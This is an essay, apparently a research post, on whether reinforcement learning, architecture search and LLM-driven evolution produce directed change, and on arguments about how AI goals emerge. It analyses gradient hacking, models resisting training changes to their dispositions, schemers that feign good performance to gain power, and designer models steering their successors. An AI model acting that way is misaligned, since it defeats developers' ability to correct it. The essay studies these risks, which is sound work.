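A base model, given enough tries, solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Guessing doesn't seem to explain the base models' success, because when the researchers read the answers to 25 very hard problems that a base model had occasionally got right, they found at least one answer with valid reasoning for 24 of them.

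Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but narrows the range of problems it can solve. The narrowing is less uniform than they suggest in their summary. On the same 821 problems, three other training algorithms matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 tries, scoring 69.2% to 69.7%.

Their explanation is that a language model has too many possible answers to explore at random. Game-playing agents such as AlphaGo Zero began with no knowledge and discovered new strategies, but a language model that strays far from what it learned in pretraining mostly produces nonsense, which earns no reward. Copying the reasoning of a stronger model, which brings in variation from outside the model, did raise pass@k at every number of tries.

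Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Later in 2025, the ProRL project reported that prolonged reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to solve.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replied in more detail in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They point out that pass@256 is practically at its maximum for any problem that a model solves one time in eight. Most RLVR updates concern problems that the model has just solved at least once in eight tries, so these updates can hardly raise pass@256, but they can lower it on other problems by concentrating the model on a few favoured solutions. Overall pass@256 might therefore fall even when the model has made real gains.

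To look for such gains, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked results on each of 976 held-out problems. The base model failed all 256 tries on 265 of them. The trained model solved 38 of these, but it failed every try on 152 of the 711 that the base model had solved. If training had changed nothing, chance would have produced about as many gains as losses, so the net loss is probably real. The gains are harder to judge because the trained model solved more than half of the 38 problems only once, and only three of them five or more times. The results also come from a single training run.

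Chen and colleagues then updated the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times in a row. This raised pass@256 above the base model's score on two hard sets of problems. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning need not narrow a model's range, but weaker evidence that the model learned anything new. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time. Since all eight answers to each of these problems were wrong, the updates only made wrong answers less likely. The gain may have come partly from spreading the model's attempts more widely.

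### When is a behaviour new?

No number of failed tries can prove that a model was incapable of something. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries on average has a better than 75% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Softmax gives every possible answer some probability, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of tries. In a sense, then, reinforcement learning always reweights answers the model could already produce. In practice, it matters whether a behaviour starts out common enough for training to find it.

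*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) proposes that training can lead a model to solve problems it almost never solved before by sharpening skills it already has. The chance of completing a chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, because every step has to succeed. If a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the chain about once in a million tries. If training on easier problems makes each step 90% reliable, the chance rises to about 12%, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen the whole solution directly.

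Other recent studies don't settle the matter. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a model with a billion weights, through training on school mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3% with one try and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256 tries. They take this to mean that the model already had the knowledge before this training. The 94.5% starting figure fits that interpretation, but the rise at 256 tries conflicts with the narrowing that Yue and colleagues found. Bangera and Gupta also measured how well the model's internal activity revealed mistakes in reasoning, which barely changed during training.

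*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) finds more change inside a model. It identifies 13 features with no measurable link to reasoning early in training and a clear one by the end, and treats them as evidence of new abilities. They could also be old features that the model began using in a new way.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separating three things that a single score combines: preserving rare but useful solutions, making reliable ones more frequent, and discovering new ones. Most of the advantage of the training method it tests comes from preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model could already solve, though the tests covered only one family of models and two sets of mathematics problems.

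All of these studies measure skills. If goals behave similarly, reinforcement learning will mostly strengthen goals that the model already sometimes acts on, and what the model learned beforehand will matter a great deal.

Even pure reweighting can drastically change a model's behaviour on inputs outside training. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* describes a small language model taught to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The two sets of questions differ only in their labels. Reinforcement learning on A made the model answer as Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and its accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. The reward never involved the questions labelled B, but the updates steadily made the model worse at them because it had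 no common behaviour that answered both sets.

The researchers built this model to fail. Ordinary models may have more flexible behaviours, and training might then improve performance on both labels. The example still shows that a model can lose a behaviour completely without training penalising it.

### Can a model influence its own updates?

So far the model's effect on its updates has been unintended. A model with goals and some understanding of its training might influence its updates on purpose. Evan Hubinger discussed this possibility in a 2019 post, *Gradient hacking*, which expanded on a footnote in the paper on learned optimisation that he wrote with colleagues.

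The post concerns a deceptively aligned model, which pursues the training objective during training only because that serves a different goal of its own. This gives the model a reason to prevent training from changing that goal. It would not need access to its own weights to do so, because the gradient depends on its behaviour. In principle, it could behave so that changes to its goal would raise the loss, and gradient descent would then avoid those changes. In terms of the dot product, the updates would either not affect the model's goal or even strengthen it, although that goal differs from the training objective.

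Commenters on the post doubted that a model could keep protecting its goal this way. Whatever protects the goal depends on the weights, so any update might weaken it. A gradient is also local, so it isn't affected by a reaction that the model would have only after a large change in its goal. One commenter had trained a small image classifier to retain a deliberate mistake. Ordinary retraining corrected the mistake, although the commenter had not tried very hard to prevent this.

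It is also unclear how such a model would arise. Gradient descent builds a mechanism only if doing so lowers the loss, at least as a side effect, and protecting a goal from change doesn't lower the loss. One commenter replied that training wouldn't need to favour the mechanism itself. Training might make the model better at solving problems in general, and a capable enough model with a goal could work out that influencing its training would help. This seems right as an explanation of why a model might try to influence its training, but it doesn't explain why the attempt would succeed.

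The essay *gradient hacking is extremely difficult*, from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that gradient hacking is extremely difficult against an idealised form of gradient descent, but that the versions people use differ from the ideal and may have weaknesses. Hubinger regards deceptive alignment as the real problem and gradient hacking as something that would make deceptive alignment harder to detect.

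A model can influence its updates more easily in reinforcement learning than by shaping a gradient through its weights, because reward can strengthen only the actions the model chooses. Experiments since 2024 have shown that some language models, when they have reason to expect that training will change their dispositions, behave during training in ways that tend to preserve those dispositions. Researchers set up most of these situations deliberately, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is in ordinary training.

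## Is architecture search random or directed?

The updates discussed so far change a network's weights, whereas architecture search changes its design. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide such a search into three parts:

- The search space is the set of designs that people allow.
- The search method chooses which design to try next.
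- The evaluation method scores each design, usually by training it for a while and measuring its accuracy on validation data, which are examples held back from training.

Direction can enter an architecture search through the space of designs, the way the search proposes them, or the score used to select among them. A search whose proposals are random with respect to accuracy can still succeed if nearly every design in the space is good or if the score reliably rejects the bad ones.

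### How the methods propose designs

Random search draws each design independently and keeps the best. The accuracy of earlier designs doesn't affect later draws, so the proposals are random with respect to accuracy.

Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, used a method closer to biological evolution. Their networks are stacks of small modules called cells, which come in two types. Each cell makes five combinations, and each combination applies two operations to earlier results and adds the outputs. The search decides which operations and which earlier results to use:

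1. Train 100 networks with random designs.
2. Draw 25 times at random from this population and take the most accurate network drawn as the parent.
3. Copy the parent's design and change one randomly chosen operation or connection. (One copy in twenty stays unchanged.)
4. Train the copy, measure its accuracy on validation images and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is, and return to step 2.

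The change in step 3 ignores accuracy, so the mutations are as random as in random search. The direction comes from step 2, where 25 draws make the parent one of the ten most accurate networks about 93% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁵). With a single draw, the method would be a form of random search. Removing the oldest network rather than the worst keeps the search from settling too early on a few good designs.

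In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le used a second neural network, the controller, to write out each design as a string of symbols. The controller's reward is the accuracy of the resulting network, and policy gradient makes designs with high rewards more likely. Each design is still drawn at random, but the distribution is increasingly directed toward accuracy. According to the review *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), the search used 800 graphics processors (GPUs) for two weeks.

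Gradient descent seems unsuited to the job, because there is nothing halfway between one operation and another. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, got round this by letting each connection carry a blend of all the candidate operations:

blend(*x*) = sum over all operations *o* of *p*ₒ × *o*(*x*)

Softmax computes the shares *p*ₒ from one adjustable number *α*ₒ per operation. If there are only two operations and their *α* values are 1.1 and 0, the connection passes on 75% of the first operation's output plus 25% of the second's. Because the shares vary smoothly with *α*, the loss has a slope with respect to each *α*. The search alternates between changing *α* to lower the loss on validation data and changing the weights to lower the loss on training data. At the end, it keeps only the operations with the largest shares and trains the resulting network from scratch. After a few GPU-days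 of search, the method found a design with a 2.76% error rate on CIFAR-10. An evolved design had reached 2.55%, but its search took 3,150 GPU-days.

These updates are directed toward improving the blended network's performance. The final network is a somewhat different target because it contains no blends and has 20 cells instead of 8. In *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019) trained 32 random designs with two different numbers of cells. The correlation between the two rankings implies that roughly a quarter of all pairs of designs changed order.

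### Did clever proposals beat random ones?

Early papers on architecture search compared their methods with very little random search. ENAS, a controller-based method that uses less computation, was compared with a single random design, and DARTS with 8 on one task and 24 on another. Li and Talwalkar gave random search about as much computing time as DARTS. In one version, they trained hundreds of random designs briefly, then repeatedly kept only the best quarter for further training. In another, they trained one set of weights shared by all designs, used it to score random designs quickly, and retrained the one that scored best.

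They tested both on CIFAR-10 and on Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The text score is perplexity, roughly the number of next words the model treats as equally likely, so lower is better.

| Search method | Penn Treebank perplexity | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier random baseline, few designs | 59.4 | 3.29% |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 | 3.03% |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 | 2.85% |
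| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 55.9 | 2.78% |

Most of DARTS's apparent advantage over random search came from the weak baseline. The remaining advantage was hard to distinguish from luck, at least on the text task, where rerunning the shared-weights version with different random seeds gave 56.5 instead of 55.5.

Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, compared leading search methods with choosing designs at random. On average, the two did about equally well. Yu and colleagues attributed this partly to shared weights, which produced rankings that did not reflect how well the designs would perform after normal training. A search method can follow inaccurate scores well without finding better designs.

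Yang and colleagues used the easiest baseline to beat of the three studies, the average random design from the same search space. They tested eight search methods on five image datasets, training the searched and random designs in the same way. In 13 of the 40 combinations, the average design a method found did worse than the average random design. The differences ranged from 3.4% below the random average to 2.9% above it.

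They also trained 214 random designs from the DARTS space on CIFAR-10. The worst reached 96.18% accuracy and the best 97.56%. Retraining a design with another random seed typically moved its accuracy by 0.13 points, about a tenth of that range. Changes to the training procedure, such as training for longer and altering the images more, changed accuracy by over three points.

Some methods do beat random search. In experiments by Real and colleagues, where each run trained 20,000 networks, evolution and a learned controller both found better designs than random search did. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) trained 2,000 random designs from another space, NASBench-101, and picked the one with the best validation accuracy. This gave 93.66% on average, while the best possible choice would have given 94.18%. That gap of about half a point is large for this field, where accuracies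 across the whole DARTS space differ by less than one and a half points.

### Direction from the search space

Random search finds designs that rank highly within a space, but its chance of finding a good one depends on how common good designs are in that space. If 5% of the designs are good, 60 random draws have about a 95% chance of including at least one, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.05. If only one design in a million is good, the chance falls to about 0.006%.

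In the popular search spaces, people had already made most of the choices that lead to high accuracy. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) points out that the successful random searches took place in spaces known to contain good designs. Yang and colleagues tried to make the DARTS space worse by replacing its operations with cruder ones, but average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. They attribute the small drop to the cell structure, which engineers had designed and the search could not change. Proposals within the space were random with respect to accuracy, but people's earlier selection had strongly biased the space itself toward accuracy.

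A language model can now do this job too. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed a network, tried out variations and then marked as many as 20 places in the best design where a conventional search could swap in alternative modules. Within the resulting search spaces, regularized evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks. The table shows error rates on three classification tasks for random search in these spaces and in einspace, a much broader space of designs built from basic operations.

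| Task | Random search in einspace, 1,000 designs | Random search in the language model's space, 160 designs | The language model's own best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 12.99% | 0.46% | 0.85% |
| CIFARTile | 69.10% | 11.28% | 11.20% |
| Chesseract | 38.54% | 33.51% | 33.84% |

Jeong and colleagues conclude that the space matters more than the search algorithm. I would put it slightly differently, because random search owed most of its result to an earlier, directed search. The language model drew the space around the design from that earlier search, and the last column shows that random search hardly improved on it, except on Language. That design had already taken up to 160 evaluations to find, and the language model had also chosen its training settings.

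A search space can also exclude improvements. On Darcy Flow, a physics task, every alternative the language model generated for the most important layers kept the same kind of calculation, so the search didn't improve the design.

### Language models as a source of mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to improve programs. Since a network's design is also program code, the method applies to architectures too. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes an evolutionary loop in which a language model "mutates" some of the better programs in a population and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, acts as the fitness function.

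The best correct programs go back into the population. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can keep the population diverse by dividing it into separate islands or by using MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites keeps the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

People still supply much of the direction. They write the evaluator, a description of the problem and a first program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts working with AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

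One way to measure how much informed mutations contribute is to replace them with random ones. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) did this in a system that searches for formulas to fit data. The system normally prompts a language model to refine a formula while keeping its useful terms. The random version replaces a randomly chosen part of the formula with another random part. Over five runs on two datasets, the language model's mutations gave more accurate formulas. The test is small, but it is the right comparison because the rest of the loop stayed the same.

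Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, made the opposite change by keeping the language model and stripping away the evolution. Their simplest baseline asks for many programs independently and picks the best. A sequential version shows the model a random subset of the earlier programs that ran without errors, but doesn't favour the ones with high scores. They compared both with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, on nine mathematical problems with a budget of $20 each. These are four of the nine:

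| Problem | AlphaEvolve, as reported | ShinkaEvolve | Independent samples | Sequential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher is better) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

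Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the sequential version did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so a few of these results could have been reversed in another run. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and more expert help, which makes its lead on the kissing number problem hard to interpret. Still, building on earlier solutions, as an evolutionary loop is designed to do, seems to help with that problem.

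Restating the uncertainty inequality problem improved the bound more than any search method did. AlphaEvolve and the three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran all improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, their three methods all reached 0.3482.

Independent samples from a language model are random only in that they don't depend on the scores of other samples. The model has learned from a vast amount of code and mathematics which approaches tend to work, and the prompt specifies the goal. Nearly all random programs, by contrast, would fail to run, so these results are not further evidence for random search. Together with *EvoMO-SR*, they suggest that much of the direction in these systems comes from the proposals and rather little from the elaborate rules for choosing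 parents, the reverse of regularized evolution.

The choice of language model may matter less than one would expect. *CodeEvolve* (2025), which describes another open-source system, tried four additional language models on one problem. Three beat AlphaEvolve's reported result without retuning, and the fourth did so when run for longer.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all these systems, the program that proposes changes stays the same. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical idea from 2003, would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic programs, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests the changes instead, as *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes.

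*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that use a language model to write software. In each round, the system selects some of these agents as parents. Each parent modifies its own code to produce a new agent, which may join the archive. An agent's programming skill therefore affects both its score and the quality of the variation it produces, as if an organism's health determined which mutations its offspring received. The archive also lets the search branch off from older agents instead of always continuing from the current best.

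The agents cannot modify the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, which lie outside their code. Other systems have changed this arrangement. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes, guides its search with a measure based on clades, groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. It therefore searches for agents whose descendants do well, even if the agents themselves do not. In Hyperagents, a 2026 system, the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

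### Do informed proposals meet Merlin's conditions?

Merlin calls a mutation directed only if it is more likely to occur where it helps than where it doesn't, and clearly more likely than harmful or neutral mutations. In architecture search, we can say a mutation helps if the new design scores better than its parent, or better than the best design so far if it has no parent.

| Source of proposals | More likely where it helps? | More probable than harmful or neutral changes? |
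|---|---|---|
| Random search, random mutation | No | No |
| Learned controller | Yes, once rewards have changed it | Perhaps early in the search |
| DARTS | Yes | Yes for small steps, if the target is the blended network's validation loss |
| Language model | Usually, because it responds to the task | Perhaps early in the search |

The entries for language models are open to question, but there is some evidence for them. Jeong and colleagues sometimes withheld a task's name and subject, so the language model saw only the shape of the data, the measure of success and whatever it could find by inspecting examples. It still produced competitive designs. This suggests that its proposals respond to the task, although some designs may just work well on many tasks.

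*LLaMEA-SAGE* (2026) describes a clearer case. Its system finds code features that have correlated with scores so far, then tells the language model to increase or decrease one of them. If the correlation had the opposite sign, the instruction would be reversed. The proposals therefore depend on the target, and they aren't blind by Campbell's definition because they use the direction of earlier errors. However, the correlations need not be causal, and following one could make a program worse.

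The share of helpful proposals should fall as a search proceeds, because a first attempt is easier to improve than a polished design. Jeong and colleagues found that their language models improved designs quickly and then stalled. The researchers ended a search after 64 designs in a row without an improvement. If one proposal in twenty still helped, a run of 64 failures would happen less than 4% of the time. By the time a search stops for this reason, helpful proposals probably no longer outnumber the others, as Merlin's second condition requires, even if the proposals are still much better than random changes.

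Merlin's standard was meant for mutations that respond to present conditions, but a language model also draws on the past. Gideoni and colleagues found that ShinkaEvolve reached the best known circle-packing result in all three runs when its prompt included expert hints, and in one of three with a plain prompt. The hints came from people who had studied earlier solutions. The bias they introduced resembles the one Livnat and Melamed propose for the haemoglobin mutation, in which selection over many generations has made a useful change more likely.

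### Benchmark scores and learned goals

All these methods optimize a benchmark score, which can differ even from performance on new examples of the same task. On the Language task, the search by Jeong and colleagues lowered validation error from 9.98% to 5.98%, but the first design it tried did better on the test data than the one it selected.

Gideoni and colleagues found a similar gap when they searched for scaffolds, the programs that control when and how a language model is called. Accuracy fell by more than 10% from the validation problems to the test problems for every search method, but by only about 5% for a simple scaffold that asks the model several times and takes the most common answer. The test problems were probably harder, but the chosen scaffolds also had lower validation scores when measured repeatedly, so they had been chosen partly by luck.

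A model's goal is even further from what the search measures. Suppose a search compares designs for the coin game by the reward they earn in training levels. One design processes images in fine detail, and a network with that design learns to recognise the coin. Another blurs small objects, and its network learns to head for the wall. If both earn the same reward, the search has no reason to favour either design. Its proposals, whether random mutations or informed suggestions, are directed toward reward but random with respect to fetching coins placed away from the wall.

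Trained weights might contain a goal, but a design can only influence which goal the network learns, through an inductive bias that makes some solutions easier for training to reach. If developers also scored each design on levels with the coin in the middle, the search would start to favour designs whose networks learn to fetch the coin.

Scaffolds are an exception because they can include written instructions. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold could add a goal in plain words, so the goal would not have to arise through training.

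### Models that design their successors

The networks that Claude designed for Jeong and colleagues were small and specialised, and their weights came from training on their own tasks. But a language model that helps develop its successor might also propose training data, reward rules or test procedures, which could influence the successor's goals much more directly than an architecture could.

A competent designer model will propose changes that are directed toward whatever the developers measure. Its proposals would also be directed toward its own goals only if it had a goal that a successor could serve, would propose different changes if that goal were different, and could identify which changes would help. The last condition is hard to meet for architectures because people can't yet tell from a design what goals a network will learn. A model could therefore aim for its successor to share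 its goals and still propose changes that are random with respect to that outcome.

A tendency to propose familiar designs would not be enough to make architecture search directed. Language models may well be biased towards architectures that are common in published research, just as mutation is biased towards transitions over transversions. This bias might even make successors resemble the designer, but it wouldn't be there because it served a goal.

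If a designer model did have such an influence, selection by benchmark score might not remove it. Suppose 90% of its proposals would lead to a successor that shares its goal and 10% would not. The odds among the proposals that developers keep are

odds among those kept = odds among those proposed × ratio of acceptance rates

When proposals are strongly skewed toward one kind, a weak filter changes the mix little. If 90% of proposals are of the first kind and both kinds do equally well on the benchmark, the ratio of acceptance rates is 1, and 90% of the kept proposals will also be of the first kind. If the score makes developers half as likely to accept the first kind as the second, the odds fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1, and the first kind still makes up 82% of the kept proposals. If developers are a tenth as likely to accept it, its share is still 47%.

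If the agent could also alter the evaluation, even this filter would be gone. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents cannot modify the archive or parent selection, but its designers chose this restriction and regard lifting it as future work.

Researchers could test for directed proposals by giving the same designer model different goals, keeping the benchmark fixed, and comparing the successors it suggests before selection acts on them. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) removes selection in a study of small programs, applying a language model's mutations repeatedly, because it was unclear from earlier studies whether populations had converged through selection or through the model's bias toward certain changes.

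## What do arguments that goals emerge through selection assume?

If two agents earn the same reward in every training level, their scores can't show which one pursues the coin and which pursues the wall. People have still tried to predict what goals training will produce, usually by reasoning about selection. They rely mainly on three arguments: an analogy with human evolution, a count of the goals that would do well in training, and an account of what reward strengthens. The arguments differ in what they assume about variation.

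### The evolution analogy

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the analogy is:

1. Natural selection favoured genes whose carriers left more descendants.
2. It produced humans, who plan and pursue goals.
3. Human goals such as food, sex and company served reproduction in the environment where they evolved. They are not the same as reproduction, and contraception lets people pursue one without the other.
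4. Training also favours whatever scores well on a measure.
5. A trained AI system may therefore want something other than a high score, and the difference may appear only in new situations.

Hubinger and colleagues draw roughly this conclusion and treat evolution as, to some extent, an existence proof, which requires only one case where selection for one thing produced minds that want another. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the analogy in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to argue for a stronger claim, that AI systems made with present methods will end up wanting things that nobody intended. The analogy supports "will" rather than "may" only if training resembles evolution in whatever caused human goals to diverge from reproduction.

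The randomness of mutation probably doesn't explain why humans eat out of hunger rather than to spread their genes. Among early humans, people with either motive might have left equally many descendants. If so, mutations directed toward reproduction would have been no more likely to produce the second motive than the first.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that simple goals take less thought to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas a child who dislikes pain avoids it without that reasoning. The other is that early humans could not see or hear anything that revealed the existence of DNA, so the whole concept would have had to be innate.

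The second cause seems weaker in machine learning, because a network's weights don't have to be encoded in something that holds as little information as a genome, and a language model can read about its own training. But the first applies to gradient training as much as to evolution. If "head for the wall" takes less computation than "find the coin" and works equally well, directed updates can train the network to head for the wall.

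*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) disputes a related use of the analogy. Some people expect AI abilities to leap once training produces a system that learns faster than the training process does, much as human culture outran genetic change. Pope attributes the human leap to the way evolution loses learning between generations. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but when a generation dies, only a slight change in the mix of inherited traits remains. Culture let people pass on what they had learned. Gradient training doesn't have this loss to begin with, because each update builds on the last.

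One reply, *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, calls this account misleading about evolutionary history. Young chimpanzees, for instance, learn to use tools by watching older ones, so animals could pass on some of what they learned before humans appeared. Other critics object that understanding the mechanism behind a past event doesn't make the event irrelevant, since by that standard hardly any historical comparison would count as evidence.

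Pope uses the gap between genes and learning to argue against a claim about speed, but the gap also matters for goals. Genes build a brain that learns and has some built-in rewards, such as sweetness, but they don't specify a person's goals. A person comes to love ice cream by eating it. Natural selection therefore shapes goals indirectly, while a gradient update changes the very network that chooses the actions. This gives developers a more direct influence than evolution had, provided that the training data distinguish the goal they want from the alternatives. The comparison also depends on which processes we match. If training corresponds to evolution, then what a finished model picks up during a long conversation corresponds to learning within a lifetime, and training shapes any goals acquired there only indirectly.

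### Is training more like breeding dogs?

Some critics of Yudkowsky and Soares think selective breeding is a better analogy for AI training than natural selection is. Breeders decide which dogs have offspring, and AI developers choose the data and the rewards, whereas nobody decided what natural selection would favour in early humans. Dogs are an encouraging example, since people bred them partly to get along with people, and most do.

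A breeder can still judge an animal only by its behaviour. Someone who selects the friendliest puppies may not know whether they like people or the food people carry. Even a supporter of the analogy can imagine dogs becoming far cleverer than us and replacing their owners with ones who play more.

Breeding is also less precise than gradient training, which adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. A dog's genes contain nothing like a concept of what its owner wants, whereas a language model can describe its developers' intentions in detail. Training could lead the model to act on that description, though a model can represent a goal without pursuing it.

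In this respect human learning is a closer match, because the brain also adjusts many connections in response to experience. But people can't choose what their brains find rewarding, which sometimes includes cruelty or cheating. Developers do choose what to reward, and in that way training is more like breeding. We can't tell from either analogy what happens when two goals lead to the same rewarded behaviour.

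### Counting the goals that would do well

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines an argument about systems he calls schemers. A schemer understands how its training works and performs well in order to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. The counting argument is then:

1. A model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It has to value gold coins, something that almost always goes with them, or the reward itself.
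2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, making staples or spreading happiness, as long as gaining power would help and doing well in training is a good way to gain it.
3. There are therefore more possible schemers that do well than non-schemers that do well.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because the last step needs a further assumption. The odds of getting a schemer depend on two ratios:

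odds = (number of schemers ÷ number of non-schemers) × (average chance of reaching one particular schemer ÷ average chance of reaching one particular non-schemer)

The strict argument assumes the second ratio is 1, as if training picked a model at random from all those that score well. Carlsmith compares this to guessing that Bob had Chinese food for dinner because his city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, even though Bob may prefer Mexican food.

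He also shows that schemer-like goals can vastly outnumber other goals without this mattering much. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals, about a million trillion trillion, for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and large training runs have far more steps.

This works only if the steps favour non-schemers. If a schemer and a non-schemer behave identically in training, the loss doesn't favour either one, however many steps there are. Carlsmith sees some hope that they might differ, because a schemer has to do extra reasoning about its long-term plan and look out for chances to escape, which might slow it down or reduce its reward.

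Carlsmith finds what he calls the hazy counting argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still earn high reward, so without a good reason to think that training avoids them, the possibility deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument is informal. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance that a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation, would be performing well largely as part of a plan to gain power.

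### Why don't networks just memorise?

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. The number of ways to answer all the problems that agree with the 992 training answers is therefore

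19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

A rule drawn at random from those that fit the data would get only about 5,000 of the remaining problems right. Real networks do much better on problems they haven't seen, so training doesn't draw from these rules at random.

Networks can represent the bad rules, but ordinary training doesn't find them. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but did little better than chance on new examples. Many of them had weights close to those of a normally trained network, which got 98.5% of the new examples right.

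Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers depending on how we list the possibilities. In Bertrand's paradox, we draw a random line across a circle and ask how likely it is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. The probability is 1/3 if we join two random points on the edge, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius as the line's midpoint, and 1/4 if we pick a random point anywhere in the circle as the midpoint. Calling a line or a goal "random" has no definite meaning until we say how we pick it.

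Several commenters on the essay replied that we should count settings of the weights rather than rules, which changes the result. Suppose a network's weights hold 100 binary digits. Memorising the training answers takes 50 of them, and the other 50 determine what the network does elsewhere. A general rule for addition takes only 10, so the other 90 can take any value without affecting the answers. Then 2⁵⁰ settings memorise the training answers and 2⁹⁰ implement the general rule, so the general rule is about a trillion times as common. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise.

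The counting argument for schemers then becomes an argument about simplicity, because a solution that needs fewer binary digits leaves more of them free to vary. If a non-schemer needs 20 digits to specify its goal and a schemer can have any goal, schemers outnumber non-schemers by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. But if scheming also takes 30 digits of extra machinery, schemers are about a thousand times less common than non-schemers. One commenter argues that this machinery requires no extra digits in a powerful AI system, which will need the ability to plan and deceive for other purposes. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning substantially outweighs any advantage from simpler goals. Nobody has measured either quantity, and nobody knows how to do the count for the weights of a large network.

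Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails too, because someone could once have made the same argument about the many ways to overfit. A possible reply is that it was reasonable to take overfitting seriously until experiments showed otherwise, and we have no comparable experiments on scheming. The success of ordinary generalisation is still relevant evidence, but it shows that networks tend to get the right answer on similar data, and a successful schemer would do that too.

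The dispute extends beyond schemers. A commenter on the essay notes that the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book explain unintended goals on the grounds that "there are many ways to perform well in training". The commenter replies that agents in the coin game learned to seek the coin once it was moved in just a few per cent of levels, although astronomically many odd goals also fitted those levels. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their objection to counting does not by itself justify so low a figure, because removing a bad reason to expect scheming is not evidence against it. They also argue that training is biased against scheming, for example because networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, but they discuss this evidence only briefly.

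### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* starts from the training process itself. So does Sam Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, from the same year, which objects to speaking of reward as something a model receives and enjoys. In outline, their reinforcement argument is:

1. Some computation inside the model produces an action.
2. If the action earns a high reward, the update strengthens the computation that produced it.
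3. A computation can produce rewarded actions without representing the reward.
4. The trained model's goals will therefore reflect the computations that led to reward, and need not include getting reward.

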